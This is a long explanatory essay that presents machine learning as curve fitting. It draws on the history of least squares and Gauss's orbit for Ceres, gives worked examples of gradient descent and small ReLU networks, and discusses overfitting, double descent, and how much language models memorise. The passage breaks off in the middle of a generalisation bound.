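# Machine Learning as Curve Fitting: What the Description Captures and Where It Misleads

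## What it means to call machine learning curve fitting

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts a mathematical function until the function handles examples of a task well, instead of following rules that people wrote for the task. Spam filters, speech recognition and chatbots all rely on it. Curve fitting is a much older statistical procedure in which someone takes measurements, chooses a type of curve, and adjusts the curve until it passes as close to the measurements as possible. Practitioners and critics often describe machine learning as curve fitting on a very large scale, and this is an accurate description of how most models are made. People also draw conclusions from it about what a model has learned, what it can never do and who should answer for its mistakes, but those conclusions need separate support.

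### The basic vocabulary

Suppose that someone has a drawer full of taxi receipts and wants to work out what a ride costs. Each receipt pairs a distance with a fare. Such a pair is a *training example*, or *data point*: an input together with the output wanted for it. A *function* is a rule that gives one output for each input, here perhaps

fare = a + b × distance.

The adjustable numbers a and b are the *parameters*, and their values determine which function of this type one has. A five-kilometre ride costs 13 euros when a = 3 and b = 2, but 11.50 euros when a = 4 and b = 1.5.

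A *loss function* is a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. A common choice squares each error and adds up the squares. If the receipt for the five-kilometre ride shows 13 euros, the second pair of values gives an error of 1.50 and adds 2.25 to the loss, while the first pair adds nothing. *Training*, or fitting, is the search for parameter values that make the total loss small. A formula can match every receipt used in the fitting and still do badly on the next ride, so a careful person sets some receipts aside before starting, as *held-out data*, and checks the finished formula against them. *Generalisation* is how a model performs on inputs that were not used in training.

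*Supervised learning* is the modern name for fitting a function to inputs with given outputs. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* explains it with the task of recognising cats in photographs. A computer represents a photograph as a long list of numbers, and the model is a function that turns the list into a label, "cat" or "not cat". The training program computes the model's outputs, measures the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces it, and repeats. In outline this is the taxi problem with many more inputs. With one input, the fitted function is a line on a graph. A second input, such as the time of day, makes it a surface in three dimensions. A photograph may supply a million inputs, and the "curve" is then a surface in a million and one dimensions.

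A *neural network* is a function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. With enough units, a network can approximate a wide variety of functions. Phones, for example, use neural networks to sort pictures by the faces in them.

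A *language model* today is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message. Its training examples come from ordinary text, where the word that actually came next is the desired output. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. Developers usually train them further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own outputs and its parameters are adjusted according to the reward those outputs receive. The taxi receipts example fits this stage less well, because nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

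### Where fitting comes from

The classic method of fitting, least squares, came out of astronomy and surveying around 1800. Observers had more measurements than unknown quantities, and because the measurements disagreed slightly, no curve of the right type passed through all of them. Least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses, the same loss function as in the taxi example. According to Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, Adrien-Marie Legendre explained the method in 1805 in a book on the orbits of comets, and the American Robert Adrain published it in late 1808 or early 1809. Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809 and added that he had used it since 1795, which began a famous quarrel over who had it first. Stigler concluded that Gauss probably did, but had failed to convince other astronomers of its importance.

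Part of the evidence is a fit with only four data points. A French survey had measured four stretches of the meridian between Dunkirk and Barcelona in order to fix the length of the metre, and the same figures could show how far the Earth departs from a perfect sphere. The usual formula of the time had two parameters:

length of one degree of latitude = z + y sin²(latitude),

where z is the length of a degree at the equator and y is how much longer a degree is at the pole. The published table contained a misprint, 76545.74 where it should have read 76145.74, and Gauss noticed it in 1799 while applying what he called "my method". When Stigler ran least squares on these figures, the flattening of the Earth came out as 1/94 with the misprint and 1/158 without it.

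One bad number can spoil a fit, but the result here also depended partly on choices made by the person doing the fitting, even with only four data points. When Stigler varied the weight given to each stretch of the survey, the result from the corrected table moved between 1/141 and 1/165. Gauss had reported 1/187, probably from a more elaborate formula that Stigler could not fully reconstruct.

### What people use the phrase for

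In technical writing, the phrase is a plain description. Broomhead and Lowe (1988) gave an early, clear statement of the idea in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, written with speech recognition in mind. They treated each training example as a point on a graph and learning as fitting a surface to those points. They did not mean to belittle neural networks. Network design was still, in their words, "an empirical art", and they hoped that thinking of it as fitting would expose its hidden assumptions.

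The same language has since entered law. The European Union's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes training data as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters". It separately defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market. Many statisticians would not find this wording odd. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recalls a joke glossary from the 1990s in which the statistician Rob Tibshirani matched machine learning terms with their older statistical equivalents. The essay also argues that a purely statistical view misses much of what made deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) successful.

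Adding the word "just" turns the description into a criticism. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, remarked in 2018, "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* published the remark with an interview in which Pearl also said he was "very impressed" that curve fitting had solved so many problems. He argued that a machine needs a causal model, not just associations found in data, to reason about what would happen if someone intervened. The criticism was still circulating in November 2026, when Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*, chose as a quotation of the day another line from Pearl, which denies that these machines have any intelligence.

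Other people find the phrase comforting. They reason that if a model is a statistical object, there is no creature in it to fear. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that AI is "math – code – computers", built and controlled by people, and that the idea that it might develop a mind of its own is a superstition. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, makes a more careful case for this view from the textbooks, but grants that a fitted function could in principle implement an agent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has attacked such reassurance, calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in a passage that Ingram (2025) reproduces in *Should we be afraid of AI?*

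People also use the phrase when arguing over who is to blame for a model's prejudiced output. If a model only reproduces the shape of its data, the fault seems to lie with the data and not with the algorithm's designers. Their critics answer that designers make choices too. The French survey gives some support to both sides, because a misprint distorted the result and the weighting also distorted it, though less.

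### Three claims in one phrase

These uses run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- The *claim about training* is that models are made by adjusting a function until it matches data.
- The *claim about what is learned* is that the result is only a surface through the data, with no rule or structure behind it.
- The *claim about limits* is that a model made by fitting therefore cannot go beyond its examples, reason about causes or have aims.

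Few people who know the field dispute the claim about training, at least for supervised learning. Clark's company trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters, as its competitors do, so he presumably accepts it. He and Andreessen disagree about whether something made this way could have aims. Pearl's remark also starts from the claim about training, and ends with a limit on causal reasoning. Broomhead and Lowe went beyond the claim too. After describing learning as fitting, they called generalisation "synonymous with interpolation", that is, with filling in values between known points. (Predicting beyond the known points is *extrapolation*, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two when there are many dimensions.) Their statement is about how a finished network treats new inputs, so checking it requires examining finished networks.

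An early example of fitting shows how the claims differ. On 1 January 1801 the Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet. He followed it for about 40 days, roughly a fortieth of its orbit, before it disappeared in the Sun's glare. Gauss computed an orbit from Piazzi's sightings to predict where it would reappear, and in December Franz Xaver von Zach and Heinrich Olbers found Ceres with the help of his prediction. ThatsMaths' *Gauss Predicts the Orbit of Ceres* (2021) notes that, despite the popular story, it is unclear whether Gauss used least squares for this calculation. Either way, he chose the values of a handful of adjustable numbers in a function to match the observations.

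The claim about training is therefore true of Gauss's orbit, but the claim about what is learned is not. His result was an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and its parameters give the size, shape and tilt of a real path through space. The claim about limits is also partly false. An ellipse does not explain what causes the motion it describes, and it has no aims, but Gauss's orbit was fitted to data covering 40 days and still gave the right position some ten months after the last data point.

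Now suppose Gauss had fitted a polynomial, a sum of powers of the input such as a + bx + cx². *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand* points out that a polynomial with enough terms can come close to an orbit over the stretch where there are observations, but it goes wrong very quickly outside it, and its coefficients have no meaning of their own. Even with the same sightings and the same loss function, the prediction for December would be worthless, and this time the claim about what is learned would be true. Knowing that somebody fitted a function to the sightings does not tell us which of these two results we have.

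In the Ceres example, Gauss assumed the form of the rule, and the fit supplied only the numbers. Rutgers' *Gauss and Ceres* notes that least squares could determine an orbit only on the assumption that the orbit was a conic section (a circle, ellipse, parabola or hyperbola), and that assumption came from earlier astronomy, not from Piazzi's data. The designers of a neural network, by contrast, do not know the rule for recognising a cat, so they choose a type of function broad enough to include good rules along with a vast number of useless functions. Whether training then finds a rule is an open question for each model. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that it often does, and that training a deep network amounts to a search for compact programs. He presents this as a hypothesis, though he says many researchers at the leading laboratories share it. The Ceres case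 cannot show whether he is right, but it does show that calling training "curve fitting" leaves the question open.

The next sections follow the order in which someone might build a model and then examine it. They begin with fitting a model and how training selects one function when many would match the data equally well. They then cover testing the model on new cases, looking inside it for the rule it uses, and asking it questions about cause and effect. After that, they discuss reward training separately because it differs most from the taxi receipts and raises the question of aims most sharply. Responsibility comes last because judging fairly who should answer for a model's behaviour depends on knowing where that behaviour came from.

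## Setting up and running a fit: data, function family, loss and training

The taxi receipts already contained every part of a fit. Before training a model, someone has to choose what the inputs and outputs are, a family of functions to search, a loss function, and an *optimiser*, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Training then tries to make a single number as small as possible:

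L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of training examples, x₁ is the first input and y₁ is the output wanted for it. θ (theta) stands for all the parameters, and f_θ is the function in the family with those parameter values. ℓ is the loss on one example, and L is the average loss. The examples stay the same throughout, so L depends only on θ.

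### Five points by hand

A simple fit might use the training examples (0,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,4) and (4,5), with straight lines y = a + bx as the function family and squared error as the loss. The best line can be calculated exactly. The inputs average 2 and the outputs average 2.8. The best slope b is the sum of (x − 2)(y − 2.8) divided by the sum of (x − 2)². Both sums equal 10, so b = 1 and a = 2.8 − 2 = 0.8. The line y = 0.8 + x misses four of the points by 0.2 and the middle one by 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16, the lowest possible for a straight line on these points.

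*Dive into Deep Learning*, a widely used textbook (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), warns that exact solutions are rare outside simple cases like this one. The general method is *gradient descent*. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The optimiser multiplies each entry by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter.

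Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, the model predicts 0 everywhere and the error is (1 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 25)/5 = 10. The gradient is

- for a: (2/5) × the sum of (prediction − y) = −5.6
- for b: (2/5) × the sum of (prediction − y) × x = −15.2

With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step gives y = 0.28 + 0.76x and cuts the error from 10 to about 1.28. The second gives y = 0.38 + 1.008x, with an error of 0.32. After a hundred steps the line is roughly y = 0.78 + 1.01x, and its error matches the lowest possible error to three decimal places.

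At a learning rate of 0.2, the first step overshoots and the error rises from 10 to almost 28. Training does not adjust the learning rate, so a person or a separate search has to set it. With millions of examples, computing the full average before every step would be too slow, so the optimiser uses a small random batch each time. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with batches of 32 to 256 examples. Because the batches are random, the parameters fluctuate around the minimum and differ a little from run to run.

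### From a line to a network

A small neural network can take the place of the line:

f(x) = c + w₁ × max(0, u₁x + v₁) + w₂ × max(0, u₂x + v₂)

A unit that replaces negative sums with zero, as max(0, z) does here, is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. This network has two of them and seven parameters. Without the max operation, the formula would reduce to a straight line, however many units it had.

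Suppose the parameters give f(x) = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2). The graph has slope 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 2, and slope 1.5 between x = 2 and x = 4. Its mean squared error on the five points is 0.10, already lower than the best line's. One gradient step at the same learning rate of 0.05 lowers the error to about 0.08 and moves the bend from x = 2 to about x = 1.93. The loop is the same as before, but it now adjusts where the graph bends as well as how steep it is. In larger networks, an algorithm called *backpropagation* computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

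Four units are enough to hit all five points:

f(x) = 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3)

That takes 13 parameters for five examples, and many other functions would fit just as well. The next section covers which of them training arrives at.

The starting values need more care than they did for the line. If all the network's parameters start at zero, both units output zero and every entry of the gradient is zero except the one for c. Training then produces the flat line y = 2.8, with an error of 2.16. Units that start with identical values also stay identical, so designers set the starting values randomly.

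The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that ReLU networks of any size, like the small one, compute continuous piecewise linear functions, and that any such function can be computed by some ReLU network. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) defines these as continuous functions whose input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, with a linear formula on each. With two inputs, the graph is a surface made of flat facets. For these networks, "fitting a surface" is literally correct. Most language models use units that multiply some of their inputs together, which makes the surface curved, but it is still a surface in the same sense.

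### What the universal approximation theorem promises

People often explain the power of neural networks with the *universal approximation theorem*, versions of which several mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between the input and the output. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some such network stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region, provided that it has enough units and that their fixed operation is not a polynomial.

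With one input, a ReLU network can follow a curve with straight pieces, and more units allow shorter pieces. Four pieces of equal width can follow y = x² between 0 and 4 to within 0.25, and forty can follow it to within 0.0025.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the network, and it does not cover inputs outside the region, where the polynomial fitted to Ceres went wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare a network to the programming language C, in which a programmer can express any computable program but still has to write the right one. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, so this property cannot explain why neural networks have been so much better at recognising pictures.

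### Pictures and text as points

In one of the textbook's exercises, a classifier sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories. Each picture is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. The target output is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. A picture and its label together make one point in a space of 794 dimensions. The simplest classifier has 7,850 parameters. It computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each category, adds an offset, and converts the ten results into probabilities.

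Such a classifier is too simple for harder pictures. Brightening a given pixel always counts for "dog" or always counts against it, even though a photographic negative of a dog still shows a dog. Hidden layers remove this restriction.

The usual loss for categories is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. It is about 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Both this loss and squared error come from choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which statisticians call *maximum likelihood*. If each output equals the model's value plus normally distributed noise, those parameters are the ones with the least squared error. For categories, they are the ones with the lowest total −log p.

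A next-word predictor uses this loss too, and its categories are the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary, called *tokens*. The phrase "Thank you very much" supplies three training examples, one for each word after the first. The same input can occur with different outputs. If "thank you very" appears ten times in the data, nine times before "much" and once before "kindly", the average loss on those examples is lowest when the model gives "much" a probability of 0.9 and "kindly" a probability of 0.1. The fitted surface therefore represents how often each continuation occurs, much as the line fitted to the five points runs between them.

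Language models are fitted at a much larger scale than the clothing exercise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models whose weights, data and code are all public. The largest has 379 billion parameters. In the main phase of training, it learned to predict each next token in windows of 8,192 tokens. The network represents each token as 6,144 numbers, so a full window comes to about 50 million numbers, and the output is a probability for each of the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary. The training text for this phase contained 15.1 trillion tokens, about 40 per parameter. *Kimi K3* is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters and windows of just over a million tokens.

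In the five-point example, each x came with the data. In a language model, the 6,144 numbers for each token are parameters, and training adjusts them along with all the others. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 1.5 billion of these token parameters. Training therefore determines where the inputs lie as well as the shape of the surface fitted to them.

### What people decided

The formula for L(θ) leaves almost everything open until someone makes the following choices.

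| Step | Five-point example | Largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Five given points | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific and multilingual text, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens |
| Inputs and outputs | One number in, one number out | Windows of 8,192 tokens in, probabilities for 250,624 tokens out |
| Function family | Straight lines | A transformer (the standard network design for text) with 61 layers |
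| Loss | Squared error | Error in predicting the next token |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent from zero, learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate set by a rule fitted across model sizes, then an average of the last saved versions |
| When to stop | After a chosen number of steps | After 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, followed by further training |

Synthetic tokens are text that the team generated with its own software pipelines, so the team made much of the data as well as selecting it. It chose the proportions of the mix by forecasting how a full-scale model trained on each candidate mix would score on benchmarks. It also set the learning rate with a fit, by extrapolating from smaller experiments. After the main phase, the team continued next-token training on more carefully chosen text, then used training by reward, a method that does not follow the formula above.

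### Barak's objection

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objects to a purely statistical view of deep learning in an essay on Windows on Theory. He accepts that the mathematics and code match those of classical model fitting, but he thinks large-scale training resembles teaching a student mathematics through exercises more closely than it resembles fitting a statistical model. A student who practises derivatives gains a skill that also helps with other problems. In the summary of a later talk, he wrote that networks develop "broadly applicable representations and skills" instead of estimating quantities from samples.

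Barak's best evidence comes from reusing trained networks. Researchers can train an image network without labels, for example by having it fill in missing parts of pictures, and then use labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal outputs. The second stage is ordinary curve fitting, so most of the useful work must have happened in the first, where there were no labels to match. Barak and his colleagues also joined the early layers of a network trained this way to the late layers of one trained with labels. The combination lost little accuracy, so the two different losses had evidently led to similar internal representations.

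The case for reuse is less clear for language models, because many tasks are next-word prediction in another form. Text that includes "the French word for cheese is" already contains a small translation exercise, so a defender of the fitting picture can reply that such tasks were in the data. That reply is much weaker for the image experiments. They count against the claim about what is learned, at least in its bare form, because a network whose internal representations help with a task it was not trained on has picked up some structure.

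Barak's other contrasts are more mixed. He notes that combining data from two sources makes fitting harder in classical statistics, whereas deep learning seems to benefit from variety. But the difficulty depends on whether the input reveals the source. If taxis charge 2 euros per kilometre in one city and 3 in another, a single line fitted to all the receipts will be wrong for both. Adding the city as an input solves the problem. Computer code and poetry are easy to tell apart by their text, so a sufficiently flexible family of functions can handle both within classical ideas.

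Barak also contrasts many classical problems, where halving the error takes four times as much data, with large networks, which sometimes acquire an ability abruptly as they grow. His example is Google's PaLM, although he cautions that the comparison covered only three model sizes. The underlying loss can be much smoother. Four of the K2-Horizon models, which differ in size by almost a factor of ten, followed nearly identical loss curves after rescaling. A smooth improvement can still look sudden on a test. If a task needs 20 correct tokens in a row, and each is right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 12 to 82 per cent.

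Barak's weakest contrast is his claim that performance depends little on the choice of loss or data, as long as the choices are reasonable. In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, the statistician Su (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of data. He points out that models trained on more code tend to program better, and that companies that publish their models' parameters almost never disclose how they assembled their training data. The K2-Horizon team compared data mixes carefully, which also suggests that the choice matters. Barak's view is better supported for other details, since Su lists several network designs and at least five optimisers that have all worked.

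Barak's last comparison is about how engineers behave. Meta's log of one large training run shows that engineers switched optimisers partway through and even considered changing the fixed operation inside the units. That would mean changing the function family in the middle of a fit, which sounds more like a teacher trying another approach. The K2-Horizon team likewise moved in stages to longer texts and more carefully chosen material. Still, each stage can be described as a new fit that starts from the previous parameters, and the fact that engineers act like teachers does not show that the model learned as a student would.

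Statisticians' broader reply is that Barak's picture of their field is out of date. Barak partly agrees, saying he means classical statistics as textbooks present it. He cites a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, who wrongly concluded from the theory of fitting that neural networks would need important properties built in by hand to solve hard perception problems. But Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, argues that language models grew out of decades of work in statistics as well as other fields. In the discussion below the post, he rejects the idea that statistical theory predicted failure for models with too many parameters, because statisticians have studied such models for decades. One commenter there traces language modelling back to Claude Shannon, who estimated and simulated language models in 1948. Another replies that statistics contributed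 little to modern models beyond the maximum-likelihood objective. Even on that view, the claim about training holds, and the disagreement is over how much the objective explains.

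## How training selects one function when many fit the data

The five points from the last section, (0,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,4) and (4,5), do not settle what the output should be at x = 5. The best straight line gives 5.8. The network with four units, which hits every point, gives 6. A polynomial of degree 4 also hits every point:

y = 1 + 4x − 4.75x² + 2x³ − 0.25x⁴

At x = 5 it gives −4. The network and the polynomial both have zero error, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them, even though their predictions differ by 10.

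### Overfitting and the classical advice

Adding one power of x at a time shows where the trouble starts.

| Best polynomial of degree | Parameters | Mean squared error | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | −4 |

If the points came from a steady upward trend with some measurement error, the last polynomial has reproduced the error along with the trend. This is *overfitting*, in which a function closely matches chance details of the training examples and predicts new cases less accurately as a result. An overfitted function is also unstable. Raising the fourth output from 4 to 4.1 moves the line's prediction at x = 5 from 5.8 to 5.85, and the polynomial's from −4 to −5.

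A family that is too small misses real patterns, which is called underfitting. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve, high for very small and very large families, and advised choosing a family near the bottom. This meant limiting the number of parameters, or adding a penalty for large parameter values to the loss (*regularisation*). *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes one standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

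A theorem supports this advice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains it in terms of *capacity*, which measures how flexibly a family of functions can match arbitrary data. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then training error and expected error on new examples from the same source are probably close for every function in the family at once. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capacity. The waves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but for suitably placed points a fast enough wave can produce any pattern of positive and negative values, so their capacity is infinite.

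### Why the data never settle the matter

Allowing a fifth power of x lets even more polynomials fit the data. The product x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) is zero at all five inputs, so adding any multiple of it to the degree-4 polynomial leaves the fit unchanged. Adding c times the product makes the prediction at x = 5 equal to −4 + 120c. This is 8 when c = 0.1 and 116 when c = 1, and c can be chosen to give any other number.

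The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalise this. They show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning outputs to inputs. Suppose the outputs are yes or no and one input is missing from the data. For every assignment that gives yes for that input, another matches it on all the data but gives no, so any method is right under one and wrong under the other.

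A method can therefore beat guessing only if it favours some functions over others and those functions happen to suit the world. This tendency is the method's *inductive bias*. It can be a restriction, such as considering only straight lines, or a preference among functions that all remain available. Suppose we keep all five parameters of the degree-4 polynomial but add 100 times the square of the x⁴ coefficient to the sum of squared errors. The polynomial that minimises this total predicts about 5.98 at x = 5, so the extra parameter does no harm when large values of it are penalised.

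Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. He fitted a degree-15 polynomial with a heavier penalty on the coefficients of higher powers of x. On three test problems, it did at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial with every amount of data he tried.

### An optimiser that makes a choice

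Training can favor one function among those that fit the data even when the loss has no term for that preference. For example, suppose a model with two inputs computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1,2) and output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, including (1,2), (3,1) and (5,0). For the new input (1,0), these three pairs of weights give outputs of 1, 3 and 5.

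Gradient descent from zero always leads to (1,2). The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1,2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1,2). With a learning rate of 0.05, they go from (0,0) to (0.5,1), then to (0.75,1.5), and approach (1,2). Of all the exact fits, this one has the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is about 2.2, compared with 3.2 for (3,1) and 5 for (5,0). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest norm in any linear model with more weights than examples, provided it starts from zero and reaches an exact fit.

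Even with the same data, function family and loss, the result depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, which may look like mere engineering details. Starting from (4,−2), which also outputs 0 for the training input, gradient descent ends at (5,0). Starting from (0,0), an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights equally and stops near (1.67,1.67), so its answer for the new input is about 1.67.

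### Networks that fit random labels

A well-known experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues undermined the classical account. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and replaced the labels on its 50,000 training pictures with random ones, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures. They then trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures. It scored 9.78 per cent on the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network scored between 86 and 89 per cent on the test pictures, depending on which forms of regularisation were used.

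Networks also fitted pictures made of pure random noise, and started to converge sooner than they did on real pictures with random labels. On ImageNet, with more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.2 per cent of random labels. Networks trained on true labels still did well on new pictures with all regularisation switched off, so regularisation did not explain why they succeeded where networks trained on random labels failed.

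A network does not need to be especially large to memorise a finite list. The team proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any outputs for n examples with d inputs each. By that count, about 102,000 weights would be enough for the CIFAR-10 pictures as prepared for the experiment.

The capacity theorem remains true, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, but its condition is not met here. A family with small capacity could not have matched random labels, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the good test scores on true labels. The same network and training procedure produced a lookup table from random labels and a useful classifier from true ones, so the training score and the design of the network cannot show which of the two someone has. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random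 labels still pick up properties of the pictures themselves, which can speed up or hinder later training on other labels.

In a further test, the team corrupted only a fraction of the labels. The networks still matched every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted instead of jumping to the level of guessing. A function can fit wrong labels and still predict well elsewhere if it is smooth almost everywhere and has narrow spikes at the mislabeled examples. For example, the line y = 0.8 + x, with a very thin spike at each of the five points, passes through all five and still predicts 5.8 at x = 5. Statisticians have proved that some linear models behave this way, and they call an exact fit that does little harm to predictions *benign overfitting*.

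### Double descent

If exact fits can be harmless, the U-shaped curve must be incomplete. Belkin and colleagues extended it by enlarging the model past the point of zero training error. In one experiment, they used 10,000 handwritten digits and a network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the output weights. When many choices of these weights fitted the data exactly, they used the one with the smallest norm.

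As random units were added, test error first followed the familiar U-shaped curve, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 units, where the network could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. With more units, the error fell again and ended below its lowest point before the peak. The team named this pattern *double descent*. It also appeared in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. There the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class, or about 50 hidden units.

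At the peak, essentially only one function in the family fits the data exactly, so training selects it, however jagged it is. The same is true of the degree-4 polynomial, which has five parameters for five points. Larger families contain many exact fits, some of them smoother, and a method that favours small norms can find those. The team illustrated this by fitting ten points with random ReLU units. The smallest-norm fit had a norm of about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 units was visibly smoother. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) presents the same idea as two separate benefits of extra parameters, which make an exact fit possible and leave room to select a good one.

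A small norm does not guarantee good predictions, however. Among the degree-5 polynomials that fit the five points exactly, the one with the smallest coefficient norm has a norm of about 2.5, compared with 6.6 for the degree-4 polynomial, yet it predicts about −15 at x = 5. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that preprocessing the handwritten digits raised the norm of their solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. A small norm helps only when small weights correspond to the kind of smoothness that the problem has.

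The peak is also easy to miss. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) presents it in image networks trained for up to 4,000 passes over the data with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong, conditions that make it pronounced. Stopping training early can remove it, and according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It also occurs outside neural networks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that adding examples can make a linear model worse if the model can then barely fit them all. Wilson traces the first reports to 1989.

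### How much language models memorise

The largest K2-Horizon model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is far from having room to spare for every example. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences to find out how much a language model can store. These sequences contain no pattern, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. The team measured this memorization in bits, as the amount by which access to the trained model shortens the shortest code for the data.

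The total amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision did not go into storage. If the 3.6 figure held for the largest K2-Horizon model, which is thousands of times bigger than the models tested, it could store about 0.09 bits per training token, enough to hold at most a small part of its training text word for word.

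Other measurements of capacity give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8, using random labels and a different family of transformers. In all of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the network and on what it has to store.

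Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages as long as the data fitted within their capacity. With more data, the models memorised less and performed better on new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them, which generalisation requires. The models trained on the most text completed training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen, so their correct completions are not evidence of copying.

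That comparison is between models trained on different amounts of data, so it does not show the order of events within a single run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed runs over time and found that memorisation and generalisation emerge at about the same point early in training and depend on each other. However, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that the two can be partly separated in a model's weights by how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in different directions.

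Models also store text very unevenly, which an average does not show. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their text, whereas a famous book may occur many times in a real training set. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested had memorised little of most books, but that two of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. "A surface through the data" is a fair description of what these two models do with those books, but a poor one of what they do with text that does not closely resemble any training passage.

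### Does existing theory explain the success of large networks?

Wilson argues that none of these findings called for a new theory of generalisation. He relies on a type of guarantee that is decades old and depends on the trained model itself instead of the whole family. Slightly simplified, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

test error ≤ training error + √[(C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

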